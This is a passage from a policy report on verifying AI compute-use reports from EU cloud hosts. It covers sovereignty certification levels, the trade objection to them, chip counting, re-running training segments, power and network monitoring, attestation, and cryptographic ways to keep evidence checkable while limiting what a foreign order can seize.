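The United States would have difficulty meeting these conditions. Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has indicated that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach". The EU's current decision on American data protection covers only companies that have joined a particular programme. The June suspension of Anthropic's models also showed that the US government is willing to restrict foreigners' access to advanced AI. But *Cloud* cites the German news site netzpolitik.org as saying that US companies may still be able to qualify, and the Commission would have some discretion in applying the criteria.

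Countries on friendlier terms with the EU might also struggle to qualify. Canada has an EU data-protection adequacy decision, but its prosecution of OVHcloud is a recent example of the kind of conflict the Data Act is meant to avoid. The United Kingdom also has an adequacy decision, but like most countries it requires its companies to follow its sanctions. A strict reading of Article 18 could leave very few countries on the list, while a loose one could admit hosts whose home states can demand records. A verifier that sees a level 3 certificate should check whether the host qualified through this exception.

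### Testing the levels on a compute-use report

Suppose the Frankfurt host obtains level 2, and a private AI company trains a model on its chips. The certificate appears to cover the relevant records. The European Commission counts metadata and telemetry (automatic readings about how a service is running) as customer data, and also mentions logs of who used the service, when, and for which functions. Such logs are very similar to a chip-allocation log. Under the level 2 criteria, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise.

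But the evidence annex defines a customer as a public sector body that has a contract with the provider, which excludes the private AI company. The host could apparently keep a ministry's telemetry in Germany and send the AI company's to its American parent without breaching the rule on customer data. It might well treat both the same way, since running two logging systems is inconvenient, but the verifier could not assume this from the certificate.

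Another criterion at levels 2 to 4 is broader because its wording is not limited to customer data. It says that "data generated by using the audited service" may not be used to train a foreign company's AI system and may not leave the EU "in any case". The evidence for this criterion includes contract terms on logs and telemetry. Read literally, the criterion could protect the private AI company's usage logs. But it appears to be mainly about AI training, so it is unclear whether an auditor would apply it to every record about every customer.

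If auditors did read it that broadly, it could also obstruct legitimate verification. A treaty body in Geneva or an authority in London is outside the EU, so the host might be unable to send either one detailed logs. The verifier would have to inspect them in the EU or rely on an exception that the proposal does not contain. The Commission presumably did not have compute verification in mind when it wrote the rule, so a reporting agreement involving EU hosts would need to address this explicitly.

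The certificate might not cover the AI cluster. Each audit covers a particular cloud service, so a provider could seek level 2 for the storage and office software it sells to governments and leave out its AI training service. Even the broader criterion would then not apply to the training logs. Billing information could also reach a foreign parent company. As evidence that a provider is really established in the EU, the auditor should check that its banking and accounting functions are exclusively there. This makes it less likely that an American finance department issues the bills, but it would not necessarily stop the European company from sending its parent a monthly breakdown of revenue by customer.

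Another gap is that the criteria expressly exclude hardware. The auditor would check that the servers are in Europe, but not whether the chips contain a feature that their designer or its government could exploit. The criteria do cover software. If level 4's ban on foreign control of software applies to the drivers and other code that a chip needs to run, a host might be allowed to use American AI chips but not that code. Very few AI hosts could then reach level 4. The proposal does not say how auditors should distinguish hardware from software, and how they do so could determine whether level 4, the highest level, is of any use for large AI training runs.

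A host could meet every requirement of its certificate and still report incorrect compute figures. The auditor would look at ownership, staff, access and security, but nobody would have to count chip-hours or test the metering software. If a level 4 host reported 6.1 million chip-hours when the correct number was 7.1 million, its certificate could still be accurate.

The audit file could be more useful than the certificate. It should contain an equipment register, records of each server's location, and purchase and delivery documents for hardware. These would help a verifier check the host's chip inventory. The auditor would have a duty of confidentiality, so the verifier would probably need the host's consent or a legal power to see the file.

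### The trade objection

American technology companies object that the stricter levels depend on a provider's nationality. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, calls the rules on corporate origin and staff nationality "discriminatory", according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. The group wants the EU to replace them with risk-based technical safeguards. It also wants to limit the restrictions to sensitive work with a demonstrated risk to public order, and to exempt trusted partners from the Article 18 screening. The US government makes a similar complaint in its November cable.

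CCIA Europe also paid for a study by the think tank ECIPE, which puts the costs at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. Most of the difference comes from effects on private companies and the cost of rewriting software that relies on American cloud services. The funding is a reason for caution, but moving complex software to another provider is expensive, and the costs would probably extend beyond government contracts, as the study claims. British companies have similar worries. In *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the trade body techUK estimates that losing access to public contracts at levels 3 and 4 would cost the UK economy about £20 billion to £22 billion over five years.

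The European Commission has not, as far as is known, replied directly to the study, but it defended ownership criteria in the proposal itself. It describes the framework as open and non-discriminatory, and says that companies from partner countries can still take part if they meet the required level. Where the rules restrict access, the Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on government purchasing, which allows measures necessary to protect public order. It argues that foreign access to data, sabotage and critical dependence on a few suppliers threaten public order.

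It is unclear whether this defence would succeed in a trade dispute. "Necessary" is a strict standard, and the United States could argue that encryption and local staffing would protect public order with less harm to trade. The Commission could answer that ownership determines which courts can give orders to a provider.

The Commission has the better argument for compute records, because technical safeguards offer less protection for logs that the host has to read. But the objection that nationality is a crude measure is correct. A British-owned host with strict access controls could fail level 3, while a European-owned host with careless security could pass level 1.

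Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. They have a point, since the Commission itself estimates that about 90% of government data could stay with foreign-controlled providers at levels 1 and 2. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU organisations support the proposal, while those who consider it discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

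### Changes under discussion

The levels are not yet law. Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, who lead the Parliament's work on the proposal, presented a joint draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson gives provisional dates of mid-March 2027 for a committee vote and April for a vote of the full Parliament. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption.

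One of the Parliament negotiators' changes would require private organisations in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess whether their most important activities need level 2, 3 or 4. AI development is not one of those sectors, so the rules would probably still not cover an ordinary AI company's training run. techUK notes that the draft would also relax the requirement to keep telemetry and metadata in the EU. That may make it easier for global cloud companies to run their services, but it would weaken the part of the proposal that is most useful for protecting usage logs.

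Ireland is responsible for drafting the Council's common position until the end of December. Wade (2026), a critic of the data-centre industry, writes in the opinion piece *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom That Could Benefit* that the Irish draft makes it easier for American companies to qualify as sovereign. According to techUK, the Council's draft also removes defence and national security from the law's scope, while the Parliament's negotiators want to put both at level 4. A certificate issued in 2028 could therefore have the same name as one of today's proposed levels but be based on different criteria.

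### A checklist for reading a certificate

A verifier can use the same questions for a C5 report, a SecNumCloud certificate or a future Union assurance level. The last column shows possible answers for the Frankfurt host, assuming the EU adopts the proposal unchanged and the host obtains level 2.

| Item | What to find out | Possible answer for the Frankfurt host |
|---|---|---|
| Service covered | Does the certificate name the AI service and data centre in the compute-use report? Does it cover billing and metering? | It covers government storage in Frankfurt. The AI training service is not listed. |
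| Date | Which version of the criteria applied? Was the certificate valid throughout the reporting period, and when was the last review? | Valid from March, but the compute-use report starts in January. |
| Evidence examined | Did the provider assess itself, or did an auditor? Did the auditor read documents, or also test who could open the usage logs? | The auditor tested access to customer files but only read the policy on billing records. |
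| Exclusions | Which customers, records, suppliers and equipment were outside the audit? | Private customers' telemetry and the chips themselves. |
| Foreign-control finding | Did the auditor find no foreign control, or find it and accept preventive measures? Did an exception for an associated country apply? | The American parent controls the host. The auditor accepted its measures to prevent access. |

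## Testing the report against independent evidence

The certificates do not require anyone to count chip-hours, so a verifier has to test the figures in a compute-use report separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits this into checking that declared work happened as described and looking for work that nobody declared. Undeclared work could run on machines the verifier knows about or in a data centre it has never heard of. Both checks are necessary because re-running one customer's correctly reported training run will not reveal that the host left out another customer.

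The same paper proposes six layers of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could in principle handle both tasks on its own, so that if one layer fails, the others still work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough to resist a determined state |
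| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Capturing all the traffic would require redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal to the host |
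| Staff interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other parties may be unable to check it |

The paper assumes that the work uses thousands of chips for months and that a state may be trying to hide violations. It concludes that the people-based layers need little preparation, while the technical ones can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. It also warns that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheating host will choose the one it is most likely to get past. Researchers have since measured error rates for some technical methods, mostly on single chips. No known pilot has tested a real compute-use report this way.

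### Counting the chips

Checking the chip inventory requires little technology. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the host's register and delivery documents. They can also install cameras to detect any later movement of chips. They need access to the building but not to customers' data. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

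Inspectors can closely examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example were fakes, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.99^300). Inspectors should also have the sampled chips perform a known calculation, since the alleged Super Micro scheme involved non-working replicas.

A sample from the register can't reveal unregistered chips. To find those, a verifier can trace chips from the factory to their destruction, check the building for undeclared rooms, and look for spending that the declared equipment does not explain. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make AI chips and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. But the delivery records may come from an American chip supplier,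 which is subject to US law even when the inspectors and the building are not.

### Accounting for the hours

Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, it can use compute accounting, which means calculating how many chip-hours they could have supplied and checking how those hours were used. The host keeps a register of its jobs, and the verifier confirms as many of them as it can by other methods. It then checks whether the chip-hours not covered by confirmed jobs would have been enough for a violation.

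In the example, the host divided the month's 7.2 million chip-hours into 6.1 million for training, 0.6 million for inference and 0.5 million idle. The training run's estimated 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP was about 1.2 × 10^24 below the EU threshold. Reaching the threshold at the same 40% utilisation would take about 0.84 million more chip-hours. The run could have reached 10^25 FLOP in any of these ways:

| Explanation | What would have to be wrong in the report |
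|---|---|
| Chips missing from the inventory | About 1,170 undeclared chips, training all month |
| Training declared as inference or idle time | 0.84 million of those 1.1 million hours |
| Missing chips and false idle time together | About 480 undeclared chips, plus all 0.5 million idle hours |
| More efficient use of the declared hours | Utilisation of 45.5% instead of 40% |

If the verifier uses chip counts and meters to confirm the hours for each use with a total error of no more than 5%, the largest possible error is 0.36 million chip-hours, less than half of the extra hours the run would need. Adding all of it to the run would bring the total to only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier can rule out extra hours as the sole explanation.

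This works only if the verifier also checks the idle time. If it confirmed the inventory to within 5% but accepted the host's figure for idle hours unchecked, the host could have used 0.36 million hours on hidden chips and 0.5 million on supposedly idle ones, a total of 0.86 million, which is just enough to reach the threshold.

Whether the run reached the threshold still depends on utilisation. If the run did use the extra 0.36 million hours, it would reach the threshold at 43% utilisation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. A verifier therefore can't safely assume 40%.

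### Re-running part of the work

The verifier can test both the operation count and the utilisation by repeating a sample of the training:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, along with the code and data it used between them.
2. The verifier randomly selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. A secure computing cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, repeats the training, and checks that the result approximately matches the later one.
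4. The verifier counts the operations in the repeated segments and uses them to estimate the total for the declared run.

The last step gives a FLOP estimate that does not depend on the host's utilisation figure. The verifier can also check how fast the same code runs on the same type of chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists an unnecessarily slow workload as one sign of undeclared computing.

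Suppose the repeated segments reach 46% utilisation. At that speed, the declared 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP should have taken only 5.3 million chip-hours, which leaves about 0.8 million of the hours on the customer's bill unexplained. If those hours were used for more training at the same speed, the true total was 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The missing hours could also have an innocent explanation, because large training runs often stop when something breaks. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, according to figures cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026). At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would have about 140 interruptions in a month. Each would have to stop the whole run for about 40 minutes to account for the missing hours. That is long but not absurd,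 so the verifier would need the host's failure logs.

Re-running a sample could be practical. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them, chosen at random, would take about 183,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 500 similar chips. If 1% of the segments were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

However, a sample can miss a few false transitions between otherwise genuine segments, so the verifier also needs checks that take little enough computation to run on every segment. Developers might also fabricate checkpoints or include unnecessary calculations in their code. Defences include making the starting model and the order of the data verifiably random, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised its supposed most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Chips can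 also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to distinguish normal variation from false records.

This method requires very sensitive information, including the model, the code and the training data. The developer and the verifier would need a cluster that both trust, and building one would take time. The method needs little from the host if the developer keeps its own checkpoints. If the only copies are in the host's cloud, a foreign order to the host could interrupt the check or give another state access to the material.

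### Measuring power

Meters outside the chips can provide evidence without relying on the host's software. The host has to let the verifier install and protect the meters, but it doesn't need to reveal customers' code. In principle, a verifier could estimate compute from energy, because every operation uses some:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

Energy use is hard to convert into a count of operations because the energy per operation varies greatly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip, depending mostly on the number format. One megajoule could therefore power anywhere from about 5 × 10^16 to more than 10^18 operations.

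The hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out can be expressed as a share of the operations the chip could perform at peak speed in the declared number format. With a trusted meter and a confirmed format, the calculated worst case was 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. In tests on a real chip, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity did not raise the energy reading beyond what honest work could explain.

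The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier also assumes that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in the AI workloads the researchers measured, and that the chip is never completely cold. But verifiers currently have no deployable way to observe the clock speed independently.

At peak speed, the chips in the example could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. Even the strictest bound would allow about 1.5 × 10^24 hidden FLOP, more than the 1.2 × 10^24 needed to reach the threshold. This comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues studied single A100s and gave no bound for a whole facility, but it suggests that a power meter alone couldn't establish whether the threshold had been reached.

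Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip was doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe to record the current going into a chip and trained software to recognise AI training, AI inference and other computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) relied on readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. This second method suits an honest host that wants to check its customers. If the host might cheat, the chips would need counters that the host could not alter.

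Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current on one chip during declared inference and idle time, then had a monitor raise an alarm whenever the current looked different. The monitor needed no examples of disguised training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for an entire data centre and searched its readings for the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

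| Study | What the researchers tested | Result without disguise | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current going into a chip | 97% accuracy on models the software had not seen | At least 99% detection for three of four disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43% to 87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
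| Kimpson | Current going into one chip running a small model | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power for a whole data centre | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught over a day with the strongest disguise |

These rates aren't directly comparable, and even a low one can create a lot of work. If a host ran 1,000 inference jobs in a month and 3.06% were falsely flagged, the verifier would have about 30 to investigate. The whole-facility method would also have limited use in the example, because the cluster is openly used mostly for training. It better suits a data centre whose operator claims to run only inference.

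Kimpson's single-chip monitor could help check the idle and inference hours in the example. An alarm would mean only that the chip was doing something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation. The verifier would also have to supervise the recording of normal work that the monitor uses as its reference. If the host secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. The recording also needs to cover several days. In one test, a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of inference wrongly flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days.

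None of this has yet worked on a real cluster of thousands of chips. In the example, metering every chip would take 10,000 meters. One meter per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Recording network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster without showing it to the verifier. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit where the data centre's network meets the outside world, and the check would work as follows:

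1. The device overwrites unneeded details in each packet of data and evens out the packets' timing, which removes places to hide messages.
2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
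5. The facility checks the match and repeats the computing that supposedly produced the data.

The host might worry that the device will leak its secrets, and the verifier might worry that the host has tampered with the device. The design addresses both concerns by splitting the light in the optical cables, so each side can observe the other's equipment without interfering. The two sides also generate random numbers jointly, because either one could hide a message in numbers it chose itself.

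The number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic. If the host misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Storage also seems affordable. For 100,000 chips serving a chatbot all year, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of original data. Disks for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient packaging could greatly reduce the amount of data.

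These are calculations, because nobody has built the device yet. The researchers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. They also assume that data can't leave the building any other way, and ensuring that would require strict physical monitoring.

The largest remaining leak would be through the AI's answers. The same model can answer the same question slightly differently, and a host could hide data in those differences. The researchers estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips working at full speed, a host could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Under the same worst-case assumptions, the 0.6 million inference hours in the example could leak about 54 gigabytes in a month, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers. Making the answers exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage, and some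 AI developers have already made progress on that.

Even a perfect gateway would not show how much compute a training run used. The customer may take its finished model out of the data centre openly, and the traffic would look much the same whether training had taken 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.01 × 10^25. The gateway could be more useful for confirming that the declared inference hours produced answers for real users.

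Recording the traffic between chips inside the cluster would reveal more about training, though the most thorough taps would require changing proprietary equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also notes that taps are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the verifier can't get the key.

A simpler option is to limit how quickly chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could generate chatbot answers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to customers' code.

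The 0.6 million inference hours in the example correspond to about 830 chips over the month, or seven such groups. If the limits worked, those chips could not efficiently join the main run. The 0.5 million idle hours would then be too few to reach the threshold unless the host also had hidden chips or higher utilisation. The limits would not show whether the inference had produced private training data, though the inference hours alone would not have reached the threshold.

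### Remote attestation

Remote attestation uses evidence from the chip. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret digital key that its owner should not be able to read. When the chip starts, secure boot allows only approved system software to run. The verifier can then send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns that number with a statement about its software, both signed with its key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the reported software with an approved version.

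Attestation can show that a particular chip was running particular software. With more development, chips could also sign records linking a model to the code and data that produced it. If the approved software reliably counted operations, it could provide the measured utilisation that the example needs. The host has to leave these features on and let the chips respond.

Timing signed replies could also help check a chip's location. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location.

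Several chip designers, including Nvidia, Google and Huawei, have built or announced versions of the underlying security features. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot ran confidential safety tests on AI models and did not test compute reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that current chips are unlikely to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips.

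### Asking the staff

Interviews and whistleblowing can begin before any of this technology is ready. An interviewer could separately question the people who install chips, run the metering system and issue bills, asking each how many chips the cluster has and what the chips were doing. Conflicting answers would give the verifier a reason to investigate further. Staff can only expose a false report if they know what the host reported, so a whistleblowing scheme could let them see the relevant figures confidentially. It could also have them meet the verifier regularly, accept anonymous reports and offer rewards.

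Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. The published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But only a handful of engineers may work on a host's metering system, and AI could further reduce the number of people involved. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses less confidence in them. No measured detection rates are known for either method in compute verification.

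Secrecy duties can also bind individual employees, such as those of the American parent or the Chinese support contractor, so an interviewee's silence about a demand for records is not a sign that the compute figures are false. Relying on national intelligence raises a related problem, because an EU authority checking an American-owned host might depend on information from the US government.

### When two sources share one exposure

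The Frankfurt host's American parent and the American company that supplied the host's chips can both be subject to US orders. A verifier that compares the host's logs with an attestation from those chips may not have two independent sources, because the attestation may depend on the supplier's signing keys, list of approved software and servers in the United States. This is an inference from how the technology works, not a reported case of interference.

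A US order could require both the cloud host and the chip supplier to hand over their records, or a new export rule could stop the supplier from running its attestation service. The verifier might then lose confidentiality or access at both companies at once. Disclosure laws would not authorize an order to make the chips sign false statements, but the verifier should not rely on the supplier's signature alone to rule that out.

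Suppose each of two evidence sources has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable because of a foreign order. If those chances are independent, the verifier has a 0.25% chance of losing both. If any order that affects one would also affect the other, the chance is 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much less useful a second source can be when one state can reach both.

For the Frankfurt host, the exposure of each source might look like this:

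| Evidence | Who produces or holds it | Foreign law that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The verifier's inspectors, with delivery records from the supplier | US law for the delivery records |
| Re-run training segments | The developer, or the host if it stores the checkpoints | The law of the developer's home state, if outside the EU, and US law if the host stores the checkpoints |
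| External power readings | The verifier, if it owns the meters and keeps the data | Probably none directly |
| Built-in chip readings | The host, using the supplier's software | US law through both companies |
| Network records | The verifier holds the hashes and the host holds the original data | US law for the original data |
| Remote attestation | The chip, using the supplier's keys and perhaps its servers | US law |
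| Staff testimony | Employees and contractors | US law for the parent's staff, and Chinese law for the support contractor's |

The verifier can reduce some of this overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a verifier might be able to take over the supplier's authority to approve system software. The verifier would still need to trust the chip's design, so external meters and inspections would still be useful. In the example, the most independent evidence of utilisation would probably be a re-run using checkpoints that a European developer had stored outside the host's cloud.

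## Keeping the evidence checkable and limiting what can be seized

A foreign state can demand the same detailed records that a verifier needs. A reporting scheme can't remove this conflict, but it can change who holds readable records, how detailed they are and how long they are kept. The table applies the main options to the Frankfurt host. Its entries are inferences from verification research and disclosure laws, and are based on the assumption that the American parent controls the host's records, so an order to either company has the same result.

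| Arrangement | What an order to the host or its parent obtains | What an order to the verifier or key holder obtains | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect less | The few records the host makes | The same records or fewer | Details that nobody can recover later |
| Report totals and keep details on site | All the details | The totals | Any view of the details without the host's help |
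| Publish a commitment | All the details | A value that reveals nothing, plus any entries the host has opened | The ability to check if the host loses the log or withholds it |
| Encrypt old logs with an outside key | Unreadable old logs, plus recent logs and invoices | The key, which is useless without the logs | Access if the key holder refuses |
| Split keys or records between states | Only what the host still holds in readable form | One share, which is useless alone | Time, and access if too many holders refuse |
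| Check on site and export the result | All the details | The result and the inspectors' notes | The chance to re-examine the evidence elsewhere |
| Use a jointly controlled cluster | The host's own copies | Possibly the material in the cluster | Time and money |

### Collecting less

A host cannot hand over records that don't exist, so Heim and colleagues want hosts and regulators to concentrate on essential data. For a count of chip-hours, the essential data are the customer, the chips and the times. The name of the engineer who started each job adds almost nothing to the count, but a foreign agency could use it to decide whose email to read.

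A host could also replace customers' names with codes and keep the list matching codes to names somewhere else. The EDPB (2021), the board of EU privacy regulators, accepts this method for sending personal data abroad if the list stays in trusted hands and the foreign authorities can't identify anyone by other means. It recommends using a lookup table instead of relying only on codes calculated from the data, which someone might eventually crack.

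Codes may not hide a large AI customer for long. The EDPB warns that patterns of use, such as when someone used a service, can identify a person without a name. Few companies rent about 8,500 chips for a month, so "Customer 14" might be easy to recognise. The host also has to put a real name on the invoice, so codes protect the verifier's copy better than the host's.

Collecting too little can make the report impossible to check. In the earlier example, whether the training run had reached the EU threshold depended on its utilisation. If the host drops its utilisation readings to protect the customer, the verifier loses evidence on that question. The scheme's designers should work out which checks need a field before removing it.

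### Reporting totals

Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request and keeping detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. The Frankfurt host would send the verifier its monthly totals for training, inference and idle time, and keep the hourly log in its data centre.

This protects the customer if someone compels or hacks the verifier, but not if a US order goes to the parent company. It also gives the host time to rewrite the log before anyone asks to see it.

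For more sensitive material, such as training data and users' prompts, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the owners could keep their own logs and submit them when asked. An order to the host would then obtain less data. But the verifier would depend on the customer, which has its own reasons to hide a violation and may have to obey orders from other states.

### Committing to a log

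A commitment is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying private AI models, lists two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so the value reveals nothing about the record, and binding, so nobody can feasibly produce a different record that matches the value. In the paper's example, an insurance company commits to its model during an audit so that it can't secretly switch models afterwards.

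Suppose the Frankfurt host's report covers June, and its log has three entries for each hour: one for the training customer, one for inference and one for idle chips. That makes 2,160 entries. On 1 July, the host commits to them:

1. It adds a long random number to each entry and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one value remains.
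3. It sends the final value, which is just 32 bytes long, to the verifier, who publishes it with the date.

The random numbers prevent outsiders from guessing what an entry contains. An entry might contain only an hour, a customer and a number of chips between 0 and 10,000. With 100 possible customers, an outsider who knew the hour could try all of the about one million combinations on an ordinary computer in seconds. A long random number makes that impossible in practice.

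The structure of paired hashes is called a Merkle tree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses one to let a company reveal a single committed entry and prove that it is the original, without revealing the others.

In October, a former technician tells the verifier that the training customer was using supposedly idle chips in the early hours of 12 June. The verifier asks for the idle entry for 3 a.m. The host supplies the entry, which lists 700 idle chips, along with its random number and 12 hashes from the tree. The verifier recalculates the final value and gets the one published in July, so the host has not changed the entry since then.

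The host could have written a false entry in June and committed to that, so the match does not show that the 700 chips were idle. The verifier therefore checks its own power meters, which show that those chips were drawing about as much power as the ones in the training run. Because of the commitment, the host can't replace the entry with one that lists the 700 chips as running a harmless test, and it has to explain the entry it made.

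A commitment also can't reveal a cluster that the host left out of the log. The host must keep every entry and random number to answer later questions, so an order to the host still obtains the whole log. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway has the same limit, because the host would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required. Their design usefully lets both sides timestamp each hash when it arrives, so neither has to trust the other's clock.

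### Keeping the keys away from the host

To protect its own copy of the log, the host has to give up the ability to read it. Public-key encryption allows this because one key encrypts the data and a different key decrypts it. The host could keep June's log readable until its customers had paid, then encrypt it so that only someone else's key could decrypt it. If a US order forced the host to hand over the log in December, the file would be unreadable.

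Some computing centres already store encrypted data without holding the keys. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes an arrangement at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS in which the institution that owns the data holds the only keys to its encrypted storage. The centre's operators run the equipment but can't read the data.

The EDPB accepts encryption as protection for stored personal data under several conditions. Only the exporter, or someone it trusts in Europe or a country with equivalent protection, may control the keys. The encryption must also withstand the foreign state's computing power for as long as the data needs to stay secret. A state can keep an encrypted file until better computers can break it, so the EDPB wants users to consider whether the contents would still cause harm by then. The EDPB's recommendations cover only personal data, so applying these conditions to compute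 records is an inference.

The key must stay outside the American group of companies. The EDPB notes that Section 702, the US surveillance law, may require a company to hand over any keys it controls as well as data. If the verifier holds the key, it can open the log only with the host's copy, so a state would have to reach both the verifier and the host. A customer that held the key could block an investigation of its own training run.

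Even with good key custody, the host would have its invoices, which tax law usually requires it to keep for years. The European Commission also doesn't treat encryption as sufficient. Under its proposed rule, a foreign-controlled host must be unable to comply with foreign requests for customer data, including encrypted data.

### Data in use

Encrypting stored files does not protect them while a computer is working on them. The billing system has to read the numbers to add up June's chip-hours, and anyone who controls that system can usually copy them. An order requiring the host to hand over new records each day would capture them before the host encrypted them.

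If a cloud provider needs readable data to do its job, and the law of the receiving country gives the authorities excessive access, the EDPB cannot envision a technical measure that would prevent that access. It reaches the same conclusion when a European company gives a foreign company in its group remote access to readable data. Encrypting the data in storage and in transit doesn't help if the provider has the keys. The EDPB accepts that future technology might make such a measure possible.

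Confidential computing is the most developed attempt to do this. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the cloud operator is not supposed to be able to read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model this way. Microsoft publishes which versions of the model and its software it has approved, and users can check them through remote attestation.

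This could protect a customer's prompts and model from the host, although a well-resourced state might still break the chip's defences. It does less to protect billing records. In principle, a protected program could count the hours and give the host only an amount to charge, but the host knows its own prices and could often calculate the chip-hours from that amount. The host also has to know which chips are free before it can rent them out.

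### Splitting keys or records between states

An encryption key can be split into three shares so that any two recover it and one alone reveals nothing about it. The Frankfurt host could encrypt its old logs with such a key and give the shares to the EU authority, the customer and a Swiss trustee. The authority could then open a log without the customer's consent if the trustee agreed, and a US order to any one of the three would not be enough to open it.

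Splitting can also protect figures that a verifier needs to add up, such as one developer's chip-hours at several hosts. Suppose the Frankfurt host supplied 6.1 million chip-hours and a second host supplied 2.0 million. Each host sends holder A a random number and sends holder B the number that, added to A's, gives the true figure. The hundreds are dropped from every sum, so 106.1 counts as 6.1.

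| Millions of chip-hours | Frankfurt host | Second host | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder A | 37.4 | 81.9 | 19.3 |
| Holder B | 68.7 | 20.1 | 88.8 |
| A and B together | 6.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |

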